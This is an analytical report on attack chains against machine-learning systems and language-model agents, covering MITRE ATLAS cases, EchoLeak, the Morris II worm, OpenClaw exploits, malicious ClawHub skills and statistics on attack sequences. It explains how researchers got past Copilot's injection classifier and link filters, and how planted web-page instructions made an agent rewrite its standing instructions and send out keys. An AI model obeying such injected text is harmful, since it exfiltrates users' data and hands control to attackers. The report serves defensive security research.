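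Everything up to the release was a conventional software supply-chain attack. The last step was specific to AI, because the attacker wrote instructions in English and left the agent to work out what to delete. Attackers have since tried similar attacks through add-ons for agents.

### Where each chain becomes specific to machine learning

| Case | Way in | First step specific to machine learning | Did it happen? |
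|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Open registration on a code server | Downloading training data | Not shown |
| ShadowRay, both waves | Jobs submitted without a login | Stealing or replacing a model | Not shown |
| LLMjacking | A flaw in website software | Checking which models an account could use | Yes |
| AML.CS0028 | Registries without a login | Finding models in container images | Yes, but tampering only in a mock-up |
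| PyTorch | A package with a duplicate name | None | – |
| Hugging Face models | An ordinary upload | Hiding code in a model file | Yes, with no known victim |
| Amazon Q | An access token with excessive permissions | Giving instructions to an AI agent | The code reached users but failed to run |

In none of these cases did a threat actor demonstrably change a model or fool one with a crafted input.

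### Whether such cases belong in an adversarial machine learning library

The organisations that founded the collection wanted it to include conventional intrusions from the start. On the *Case Studies Page* they asked contributors for attacks that compromise "the confidentiality, integrity or availability" of a commercial machine learning system, but did not require the attacker to use a technique that acts on the model. The Clearview AI case therefore qualifies, even though they noted that it involved no adversarial machine learning.

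One argument for this policy is that a break-in can give attackers what they need for a later attack on the model. In Microsoft's Azure exercise, an ordinary login led to the files that the team used to prepare misleading inputs. If the library left out the login, readers would get the impression that attackers already have the model when they start. Another argument is that, as Oligo observed, "AI experts are NOT security experts", and the people who set up Ray clusters are more likely to look for threats in a catalogue about AI than in one about corporate networks.

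However, conventional attacks already have a catalogue, ATT&CK. Its *ShadowRay* entry covers the first wave, so MITRE now describes the same campaign in two places. The defences are conventional too. A firewall rule would have protected a Ray cluster whether or not it was training a model, and advice about robust models would only distract its owner. The NIST guide also leaves such attacks to conventional security.

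A more serious objection is that including these cases can make the library misleading. The ATLAS records for Clearview AI, ShadowRay and AML.CS0028 all contain hypothetical steps against a model, and MITRE gives these the same technique labels as real ones. For example, the last step of AML.CS0028 is labelled "Evade AI Model", although nobody deployed the altered model. A search of ATLAS for that technique would return this case alongside the Cylance bypass, in which researchers got malware past a working product.

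ATLAS should keep the Clearview AI and ShadowRay cases but separate their hypothetical steps from the documented ones. For a company that wants to know how its models might be stolen, these cases are among the most useful in ATLAS, because they show real systems that strangers could enter. A researcher counting how often attackers manipulate models should leave both out, since neither has evidence that anyone touched a model.

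## Attack chains through language-model assistants and agents

An assistant built on a language model has many of the permissions that an intruder would otherwise have to obtain. In the Clearview AI case, a stranger needed an account to see the code and then credentials from the code to open the storage. An assistant can read its owner's email, open company files and send messages while handling an ordinary request. If an attacker's text changes how the assistant uses those permissions, a single instruction can be enough to gain access, collect data and exfiltrate it.

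### Three conditions for stealing data

An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant reads content that an outsider can influence, has access to private data, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

Suppose the firm in the earlier invoice example gives its accounts clerk an assistant that summarises incoming mail, looks up supplier records and sends replies. A spammer who wanted the suppliers' bank details would normally have to steal a login, find the records and copy them out. Now the spammer can email the clerk a message with hidden instructions to look up the details and send them to an outside address. When the clerk asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the message and can use its own permissions to carry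 out the instructions.

The firm could break this chain by removing any of the three conditions. If the assistant ignored mail from outside, the spammer couldn't reach it. If it couldn't open supplier records, it would have little to send. If it needed the clerk's approval to send anything, the spammer might still distort the summary but would probably not get the data. Each change would also make the assistant less useful.

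*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates attacks that defeat a model's safety training from attacks that misuse access the assistant already has. The spammer only needs the assistant to look up a supplier and send an email. These are routine tasks that the model wouldn't normally refuse, so training it to refuse harmful requests gives little protection here.

The three conditions apply to theft but not to every kind of harm. An assistant that can delete files or make payments can do damage without sending out any data. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists a demonstration in which a malicious calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices.

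### Reconnaissance after entry

The spammer who sent the fake invoice read job advertisements before contacting anyone. An attacker who hijacks an assistant can do some of this research after getting in, by having the model list the files, tools and other agents it can reach. For this reason, Brodt and colleagues divide such attacks into seven stages and put reconnaissance after the stages in which the injected text reaches the model and overcomes its restrictions.

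An attacker may not know which system will read an injected prompt. Instructions on a public web page might reach an email assistant, a coding agent or a chatbot with no tools. The prompt can therefore tell the model to check what it has access to first, and then choose a suitable action. McHugh recommends recording an injected prompt's goals in order, because a later request may depend on the list of tools that an earlier one asked for.

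This stage has few documented examples. Brodt and colleagues compare 36 attacks and studies and mark it in only one, a demonstration from 2024. In many of the others, the attackers prepared their text for one known product and decided the later steps in advance. Another example is the Microsoft operation mentioned earlier, in which testers used prompt injection to learn an application's internal functions.

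Reconnaissance after entry also leaves traces that a firm can record. The firm can't see who reads its job advertisements, but it can log what its assistant looks up and notice when a request for a summary leads to a search for passwords.

### EchoLeak: data theft without a click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send out confidential data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the disclosure that Willison's post discusses, explains how the researchers got past each obstacle.

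| What the attack had to do | Obstacle | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Get instructions to the model | A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection | They addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Have Copilot retrieve the email | Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to a question | They repeated the instructions under headings on many office topics |
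| Collect valuable data | An outsider doesn't know what the employee's files contain | They told the model to pick the most sensitive information it had |
| Put the data in a link to their server | A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers | They used a less common way of writing links |
| Send the data without a click | An employee might ignore the link | They used an image, which the browser loads automatically |
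| Reach their server | The browser loaded images only from approved sites | They went through an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses |

The last two rows show refinements of an attack that already worked. An ordinary link required the employee to click. An image removed the need for a click, but the browser blocked it. The researchers first got around the block through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but the employee then had to accept an invitation. They then used the Teams service, which required no action from the employee.

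The "zero-click" attack still requires the employee to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. The researchers could have studied the employee to predict those questions, but one long email covering many topics worked better. They also let the model select the data, so they didn't need to know which files existed.

Two of Copilot's design choices linked the steps of the attack. Copilot put a stranger's email and the company's internal files into the same context, the text a model has available when it writes an answer. This linked entry to collection, because the model could apply the email's instructions to the files. Copilot's chat page also loaded images automatically and trusted a service that would forward requests to any address, which linked collection to exfiltration.

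Blocking the Teams service alone would not have stopped the versions of the attack that needed a click or an accepted invitation. If Copilot had kept outside email separate from internal files, the email could still have corrupted an answer, but it could not have exposed internal data. Even in the full attack, the researchers could get only what was in the context, such as the chat history and the files retrieved for that conversation, not everything the employee could open.

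*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers. The changes included removing the less common links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers.

EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable to this chain, but researchers developed it and nobody is known to have stolen data with it. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and Brodt and colleagues list two demonstrations from August 2024, against Slack's AI and Copilot itself. Despite these earlier attacks and the lack of any known theft, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt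 injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or could steal only certain data.

### Morris II: from one mailbox to the next

EchoLeak exposed only one employee's data. Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi introduced in March 2024, can also spread from one person's assistant to another's. It is a worm, meaning it copies itself to new victims, but it consists of text in an email instead of a program.

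According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the text has three parts. One persuades the model to give it priority, another tells the model to repeat the whole text in its output, and the third contains the harmful task. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker emails someone whose assistant automatically stores incoming mail for later use.
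2. While writing another message, the assistant retrieves the stored email as background.
3. The model copies the attacker's text into the new message and adds private details from the victim's mail.
4. The message goes to another person, whose assistant stores it in turn.

The assistant's ability to read private mail and write messages is enough for theft. The worm can spread only if each assistant also stores what another assistant has written, without separating it from text that its user trusts. If the assistants discarded retrieved instructions before writing, or users checked every draft, the attacker might still reach the first mailbox but would have trouble reaching the second.

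The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, a collapsed US energy company. In one configuration, about one in five messages generated by an infected assistant compromised a new one. At that rate, an assistant that wrote to ten new people would infect two of their assistants on average, and each of those could infect two more. If it wrote to only four, the average would be 0.8, and the outbreak would tend to die out. This calculation assumes that every recipient uses a similar assistant, which an attacker could not arrange on public email.

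*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that the researchers showed the worm was feasible, but that nobody had observed it spreading on public email systems. Because they tested it in a controlled set-up rather than on a live mail service, there is no vendor fix to compare with Microsoft's.

More recent worms have also run only in laboratories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies spread between different agent platforms in controlled research environments. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) studies a different threat, in which the attacker supplies the language model and uses it to work out how to break into each new computer. That worm ran inside a contained virtual network.

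### The four OpenClaw cases

OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on the user's own computer. It takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and can browse the web and run commands. Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and later OpenClaw. Users can extend it with skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub (formerly ClawdHub). Skills are packages of instructions for particular tasks.

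On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw that covered four attacks. Researchers carried out all four, although the accompanying announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), refers to "OpenClaw incidents".

| Case and MITRE's date | Who acted | Precondition | Trust boundary crossed | Furthest point shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
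| Exposed control interfaces, 25 January | Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln | An outsider can reach the owner's control page without logging in | From the internet to the owner's controls | O'Reilly read credentials and controlled the agent's container |
| Poisoned skill, 26 January | O'Reilly | A user installs the skill, uses it and approves a command | From a public marketplace to the agent's instructions | Users' computers sent a harmless signal |
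| One-click code execution, 1 February | The security company depthfirst | A user who has logged in to the control page of an unpatched version opens a malicious page | From a website to a program on the user's computer | A harmless test command ran |
| Lasting remote control, 3 February | The security company HiddenLayer | A user asks the agent to summarise a malicious page, with default settings | From a web page to the agent's standing instructions | The agent fetched new tasks and sent out stored keys |

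A trust boundary is a point where content or authority passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust.

#### Exposed control interfaces

O'Reilly searched the internet for the title of OpenClaw's control page and found hundreds of these pages. According to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the ATLAS record, he found keys for Anthropic's models and credentials for Telegram and Slack on exposed agents. He also had an agent reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives at the start of each conversation. This was reconnaissance after he had gained access, although he did it by hand.

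The record's last two steps, copying private conversations and impersonating the owner, are hypothetical. The record also labels O'Reilly's prompt "indirect", which is wrong because he typed it directly into the control page.

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) explains why some pages were open. By default, OpenClaw accepted only connections from the same computer and required a login. If the owner put a proxy (an intermediate server) in front of it, earlier versions could treat outside visitors as local and skip the login. OpenClaw has since fixed this. The HiddenLayer team found more than 17,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, but many may still have required a login.

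The faulty login check let O'Reilly in, and unencrypted credentials gave him a route to the owner's other accounts. OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk of token theft as high because OpenClaw stores tokens unencrypted.

Retellings of this case have added details. Adversa AI's guide credits MITRE with finding the exposed pages and describes a malicious skill and a channel for lasting remote control. The ATLAS record contains no steps for persistence or remote control.

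#### The poisoned skill

According to MITRE's summary, O'Reilly's skill, "What Would Elon Do?", reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. O'Reilly told The Stack, in *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*, that he had inflated the count himself by repeatedly requesting the file. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* also reports that a script added the 4,000 downloads. Because a flaw in the marketplace's counter allowed this, the figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

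The false count was still part of the attack chain because it made the skill look popular and therefore safe. Developers in seven countries then downloaded the skill, though neither news outlet gives a number.

According to the ATLAS record reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, Anthropic's Claude Code ran the skill, not OpenClaw. It read every file in the skill, including one with hidden instructions to contact O'Reilly's server. The marketplace didn't show users all of these files before they downloaded the skill. Claude Code asked for permission to run the command to contact the server, but the server's web address resembled the marketplace's, and the user agreed.

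The download led to the command because the agent treated everything in the skill as instructions and the marketplace hid some of what the agent would read. O'Reilly's command only contacted the server, though he could have carried out the thefts and installed the malware described in the record's last step.

#### One-click code execution

*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes an attack that did not require fooling a language model. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a link, connected to that server and sent it the user's access token without asking. A malicious page could therefore steal the token as soon as the user opened the page.

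The attacker could use the stolen token even against an agent that accepted only local connections, because the attacker's page was running in the user's browser, on the same computer as the agent. OpenClaw didn't check which website a connection came from, so the page could connect to the agent and present the token. GCVE's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, confirms that "the victim's browser acts as the bridge".

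The researcher used the same token to change the safety settings, turning off requests for approval and moving commands out of the sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can damage. This let the researcher go from accessing the agent to controlling the computer. If OpenClaw had required a separate login to change its safety settings, someone who stole the token could still have read the user's messages but would have had to find another way past the sandbox.

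OpenClaw's fix makes the control page ask the user before it connects to a new server. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the flaw has a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and doesn't affect versions from 2026.1.29 onwards. Another researcher reported the same flaw independently of depthfirst. On 3 February, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), CISA recorded exploitation only at the proof-of-concept stage. That day, McCauley and colleagues estimated that about a third of the exposed servers still ran unpatched versions.

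#### Lasting remote control

HiddenLayer's attack depended on fooling the model. Its researchers hid instructions on a web page and imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate the model's reasoning from other text. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the model ran a command that downloaded the researchers' program.

The program added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. By default, the agent also checks this file for tasks every 30 minutes. The new instructions made the agent fetch more tasks from the researchers' server, and one of these tasks made it send out the user's stored keys. The researchers could then change the agent's instructions without getting the user to open another page.

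A single web page could give an attacker lasting control because the agent could edit its own standing instructions. McCauley and colleagues recommend a strict barrier between the agent's working files and its instructions, and user approval for any changes. They describe design changes like these, but no patch for the attack as a whole. Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenClaw or Open Door?* that researchers at the security company Zenity also gained lasting control of OpenClaw through indirect prompt injection, without exploiting a software flaw.

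In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and found that attackers often insert malicious content at one time and place and activate it at another. In the HiddenLayer case, a user who noticed something odd might look for the cause in the current conversation, when it was actually a web page from days earlier.

#### How approval and marking failed

The accounts disagree about whether OpenClaw asked users for permission before running commands. O'Reilly said it asked so often that people stopped reading the requests. According to depthfirst, it asked before dangerous commands by default. McCauley and colleagues, writing two days after depthfirst, said it never asked. The software was changing quickly, so the teams may have used different versions or settings.

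Knowing that an agent has an approval feature is therefore not enough to rely on it. In O'Reilly's case the user approved the command, in depthfirst's the attacker turned off the approval requests, and in HiddenLayer's no request appeared.

Marking outside text as untrusted also proved weak. Reddy and Gujral suggest it as a defence against attacks such as EchoLeak. OpenClaw already marked some outside content, but HiddenLayer's researchers got around this with markers that looked slightly different from the real ones. The defence still depended on the model to distinguish real markers from fake ones. A rule that the model cannot override, such as blocking changes to the instruction file, avoids that dependence.

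Evidence for most proposed defences is limited. Truong-Le and colleagues identified 660 pairs of an attack and a safeguard that might stop it. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of these pairs (42%), and strong protection was uncommon.

### Thefts through the skill marketplace

Attackers were already targeting OpenClaw users while MITRE was preparing its four cases. For *ClawHavoc*, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. According to PolySwarm, the campaign's skills installed software that steals passwords from Macs, opened connections for remote control, or directly copied a file of tokens for AI services. McCauley and colleagues also reported skills that installed the same password-stealing software.

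These reports establish that somebody was distributing malware to OpenClaw users, but not that anyone fell victim to it. Download counts don't establish that either. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill with 7,743 listed downloads, but O'Reilly had shown a week earlier that anyone could inflate such a number. ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February, and the attacker returned with a renamed version the same day.

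ClawHub then began scanning skills for malware, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two delivered password-stealing software, and another had a file that exceeded the scanners' size limits. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

The two password-stealing skills posed as assistants for financial traders. As Unit 42 describes them, each claimed to need an extra component before it would work and pointed to a page with a command to run. The chain after publication was short:

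1. A user installed the skill.
2. The user or the agent ran the command to install the supposed component.
3. The command installed malware that could steal passwords and other data.

PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* lists 18 steps for HiddenLayer's attack, and its *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* lists nine for depthfirst's. These totals exaggerate the difference, because ATLAS also counts preparation. Five of HiddenLayer's steps involve developing resources such as the malicious prompts. After the agent read the page, HiddenLayer's attack had about five main steps: run a command, change the standing instructions, fetch a task, collect the keys and send them out.

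The marketplace attackers could use a shorter chain because they wanted passwords and didn't need to keep control of the agent. Once their malware was running, it could take the passwords without further help from a language model. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account publish a skill, and OpenClaw ran commands outside a sandbox by default, so a stranger's skill could lead to commands running directly on the user's computer.

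This difference fits MITRE's maturity grades from February, which rated the compromise of AI software supply chains as "realized", but poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and escaping from its sandbox as only "demonstrated". The last three grades may have been too low. Four days earlier, VirusTotal (2026) had reported skills in active use that changed how an agent would behave the next time it started. If threat actors wrote those skills, as the report implies, some real attacks already included the kind of persistence HiddenLayer demonstrated.

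An attack with even fewer steps targeted AI systems that examine malware. McHugh describes a malicious program, found outside any laboratory, that contained text telling an AI analyst to declare it harmless. The attacker needed only a false verdict from the model, so the attack required no channel for sending data back. McHugh calls this an attempted injection, so the sample is evidence that a malware author tried the method, but not that it deceived any AI system.

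## Comparing many cases to find common sequences and shared steps

HiddenLayer's researchers and the thieves on ClawHub attacked the same agent in different ways. A company that can't defend against every step of every known attack needs to know which steps recur and what tends to follow them. Analysts have three main ways to find out. They can count the cases that contain a technique, count how often one step follows another, or merge the cases into one graph and look for a chokepoint, a step that many recorded attack paths pass through.

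### Three methods applied to three cases

Three attacks from earlier sections are enough to show how the methods work. The sequences below come from *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), which compares attacks by tactic rather than by technique. Resource Development means acquiring or building what the attack needs, and Attack Staging means preparing the attack on the model.

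| Case | Sequence of tactics |
|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Resource Development → Attack Staging |
| Cylance | Reconnaissance → Model Access → Resource Development → Attack Staging → Defense Evasion |
| Azure | Reconnaissance → Initial Access → Collection → Attack Staging → Model Access → Impact |

The simplest way to compare the cases is to count how many include each tactic. Attack Staging appears in all three, Reconnaissance in two and Initial Access in one. But a count doesn't show the order of the steps or how much the steps under one label differ. For Attack Staging, one team trained a copy of a filter, another added text from a game to malware, and the third used stolen files to prepare misleading inputs, so no single defence would have stopped all three.

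To study order, an analyst looks at each pair of neighbouring steps and calculates a transition frequency:

f(A → B) = n(A → B) / n(A)

Here n(A → B) is the number of times B comes directly after A, and n(A) is the number of times any step comes directly after A. In the table, a step follows Model Access twice: Resource Development in the Cylance case and Impact in the Azure case. Each transition therefore has a frequency of 1/2, or 50%.

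A transition frequency measures how often one step directly follows another, not whether the second depends on the first. In the Azure case, Attack Staging comes directly before Model Access, but the team could have found the interface first. *Mining Temporal Attack Patterns from Cyberthreat Intelligence Reports* (Rahman, Wroblewski and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by using separate labels for three relations that a plain numbered list can't distinguish: steps that happen one after another, steps that overlap because one needs the other, and steps that merely belong to the same phase.

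A transition frequency also covers only two consecutive steps. If A often leads to B, and B often leads to C, it doesn't follow that any attacker went from A to B to C.

To merge the cases, the analyst draws each tactic once and copies in the arrows from every case. MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow*, a set of training slides, advises defenders to concentrate on early steps and chokepoints instead of trying to cover every technique. In the three cases above, Attack Staging looks like a chokepoint because every attacker passed through it. The merged graph, however, also contains this route:

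```
                 Cylance                  Azure
Reconnaissance ----------> Model Access ---------> Impact
```

Merging cases into one diagram can create a route that no attacker took, by joining the start of one attack to the end of another. Such a route can make Attack Staging look avoidable. Merging can also create a false chokepoint, where a step looks unavoidable only because different actions share a label. An analyst can catch the first error by marking every arrow with the name of its case, but catching the second requires checking what the attackers did.

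### The first large comparison

Tidjon and Khomh made the first large comparison of attacks on machine learning systems. They collected 89 scenarios: the 15 cases then in ATLAS, 14 research papers, and 60 entries from the AI Incident Database, found by searching for the word "attack" in the years 2018 to 2022. Only 13 of the 60 entries showed any tactic they could identify, and combining similar entries left eight distinct events. Their sequences therefore come from 37 cases: the 15 from ATLAS, the 14 papers, and these eight events.

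Attack Staging was the most common tactic, appearing in 30 cases, followed by Impact in 21 and Resource Development in 15. Attacks most often began with Reconnaissance or Attack Staging. The longest sequence that appeared in more than one case ran from Reconnaissance through Resource Development, Model Access and Attack Staging to Impact. The shortest went straight from Attack Staging to Exfiltration or Impact.

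The research papers strongly affect which entry points appear most common, because a paper's first step is where the experiment starts rather than where an attacker would get in. Of the 37 cases, 16 begin with Attack Staging, and 13 of those are papers. None of the 15 ATLAS cases begins with Attack Staging, and ten of them begin with Reconnaissance.

The papers also change which step most often follows Attack Staging. These figures come from a count of the sequences in Tidjon and Khomh's table:

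| Next step after Attack Staging | All 37 cases | Without the 14 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | 12 of 30 (40%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Impact | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Exfiltration | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Model Access | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Other tactics | 4 of 30 (13%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |

With the papers included, a defender would conclude that attackers usually go on to evade detection, but without them the most common next step is Impact. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the numbers are so small. The 37 sequences contain 91 transitions, while 12 tactics allow 132 ordered pairs of different tactics, so the average pair appears less than once. Counting by technique would be even worse, since about 101 techniques allow more than 10,000 pairs.

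In the table, Impact follows Defense Evasion with a frequency of 100% because single acts of fooling a model were recorded as two steps. The transition appears nine times, and in every case both steps have the same technique, which ATLAS then called "Evade ML Model". ATLAS lists that technique under both tactics, and Tidjon and Khomh entered it under each. The frequency therefore doesn't show what attackers do next.

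Some of the repeated sequences also come from related work. Two cases share the sequence Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Attack Staging and Defense Evasion, and researchers at Palo Alto Networks carried out both. Two of the three cases that consist only of Attack Staging and Impact concern Tesla's Autopilot. One is a report by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, and the other is almost certainly a news story about the same research, in which small stickers on the road misled the car, though the two entries name different types of target model. If they describe the same event, the number of distinct events falls from eight to seven, and the number with this sequence falls from three to two.

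#### The Libyan drone

Such a dataset can include events that are not attacks on machine learning, as the coding of one news story shows. According to the news summary that Tidjon and Khomh reproduce, a military drone attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war, possibly without human control.

They code this as Active Scanning, under Reconnaissance, followed by Cost Harvesting, under Impact. Active Scanning means probing a victim's computers for weaknesses. Cost Harvesting means running up the bill for a victim's AI service, for example by sending it wasteful requests. The news summary describes neither. In the story, the drone was the weapon, and nobody attacked its model.

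Their table of sequences changes the first step of the drone case from Reconnaissance to Resource Development, and their total of 15 cases for Resource Development includes it. They also record the drone's model as a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, although the summary doesn't mention the model. The drone case is therefore one of the 11 they use to conclude that attackers targeted this type most often.

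Besides the drone, the eight events include another doubtful entry, the theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by code on a blockchain. The theft involved no machine learning model.

### Longer chains in attacks on language models

Brodt and colleagues compare a more uniform group: 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, all involving instructions given to a language model. They call this kind of attack "promptware" and divide it into seven stages:

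1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance: the model reports what it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive for later use.
5. Command and control: the hijacked system keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
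7. Action on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data.

Their main finding is that the chains have grown, from two or three stages in 2023 to four or five in many later cases. No case has more than five. A recount of their table, row by row, gives the following:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
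| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

Twenty-two cases reach at least four stages. The paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and its introduction "at least fifteen". Fifteen is the number of such cases from 2025 and 2026 alone, so the introduction probably leaves out the seven from 2024. The paper also gives two different counts of the 2024 cases with persistence. One passage gives five, which matches the table, and another gives six.

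The recount supports the claim that longer chains have become common, but it doesn't show a steady rise in length. Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and there are only three cases from 2023. After that, the average rose only from 3.75 to 3.95 stages.

The number of stages also depends on how readers interpret the definitions. Every case has an initial access and an action on objective, so every chain has at least two stages. All but three also have privilege escalation, which Brodt and colleagues define as getting past a boundary that would otherwise block the behaviour. For EchoLeak, they count Copilot's automatic mixing of outside email with internal files as privilege escalation. That was a normal feature of the product, so a stricter reader could leave it out and count three stages instead of four.

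### A worked example: do attacks that persist also spread?

The table records which stages each case included, but not always their order. It can therefore show which stages tend to occur together, but not how often one stage follows another. Persistence plausibly helps an attack spread, because instructions that stay in a mailbox or a memory have more chances to reach another system.

The attack has persistence in 17 cases and spreads in 11. Six cases have both: Morris II, AgentFlayer, IdentityMesh, AgentHopper, ZombieAgent, and a calendar invitation that hijacked Google Assistant.

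| | Spread | Did not spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| No persistence | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 11 | 25 | 36 |

Attacks spread in 6 of the 17 cases with persistence (35%) and in 5 of the 19 without it (26%). This gap of nine percentage points is very weak evidence that persistence and spread are linked.

If the two stages were unrelated, about 17 × 11/36 = 5.2 cases would have both by chance. The actual number is 6. Assigning the 11 "spread" marks to the 36 cases at random would put six or more of them on the 17 persistent cases about 41% of the time, so a gap this large would be ordinary even if persistence made no difference.

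The gap is also sensitive to small decisions about which cases to include and what counts as persistence:

| Way of counting | Spread with persistence | Spread without it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 of 17 (35%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 9 |
| Without the 2023 cases | 6 of 17 (35%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 4 |
| Without Johann Rehberger's cases | 5 of 11 (45%) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 22 |
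| Without Ben Nassi's cases | 4 of 15 (27%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 4 |
| Including persistence through ordinary malware | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 2 |
| Excluding stored messages and documents | 2 of 8 (25%) | 9 of 28 (32%) | −7 |

The 2023 cases have neither persistence nor spread, which makes the two stages look related. Part of this apparent link may exist because later products had more memory and more connections to other software, which would make both stages more common even if neither helped the other.

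Rehberger, a security researcher, produced 12 of the 36 cases. Nassi, who co-wrote the comparison, also co-wrote three of the studies in it. A researcher who finds a trick that works on one product has good reason to try it on others, so cases by the same person aren't independent. Rehberger planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory in September 2024, used the same memory for remote control in October, and published a similar attack on the coding assistant Windsurf in 2025. Because the same person produced all three, they shouldn't be counted as three independent signs that attackers favour persistence.

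Two of the cases may also describe the same attack. In October 2024, Rehberger took over Claude's computer-use feature through a web page. The other case comes from a talk he gave at a conference in December 2025, and it has the same target, the same entry point and a very similar result. Brodt and colleagues give the earlier case three stages and the later one four, because they count spread as a stage only in the later one. If the talk repeated the earlier attack, part of the growth in chain length comes from a change in how the cases were coded.

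The last two rows of the table concern the definition of persistence. In two cases the attacker used the language model to install ordinary malware, which then stayed on the computer. Brodt and colleagues don't count this as persistence because it happened outside the model's instructions. A company cleaning up after such an attack would count it, and counting both cases nearly closes the gap.

However, nine of the 17 persistent cases rely on a message or document that stays where the attacker put it until the assistant retrieves it again. In EchoLeak, for example, the malicious email provided both initial access and persistence. Counting only attacks that wrote themselves into something more lasting, such as the model's memory, reverses the gap.

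Definitions can also guarantee a pattern. Both cases with command and control necessarily have persistence, because Brodt and colleagues define command and control as possible only after persistence.

### MITRE's OpenClaw attack graph

In its investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE merged the four researchers' attacks into a single graph of ATLAS techniques. It names prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to the agent's configuration as common techniques. MITRE recommends using the most frequent techniques to identify "the most likely vulnerabilities", and treats the maturity grades as a rough guide to real-world likelihood. Sundar describes the result as "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

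The graph is a useful summary of how attackers might reach an agent's tools from very different starting points, but it can't support the claims about likelihood. Researchers carried out all four attacks within ten days, and O'Reilly carried out two of them, so the graph doesn't show what real adversaries rely on. Even if the four were a random sample of attacks on OpenClaw, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of attacks using a technique found in three of them would run from about 19% to 99%. The maturity grades don't measure how often attackers use a technique either.

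In the same weeks, real attackers were publishing hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, but only one of the four cases in MITRE's graph came through it. Someone who set priorities by frequency in the graph might put prompt injection well ahead of malicious skills, though the ClawHub evidence suggests a different ranking.

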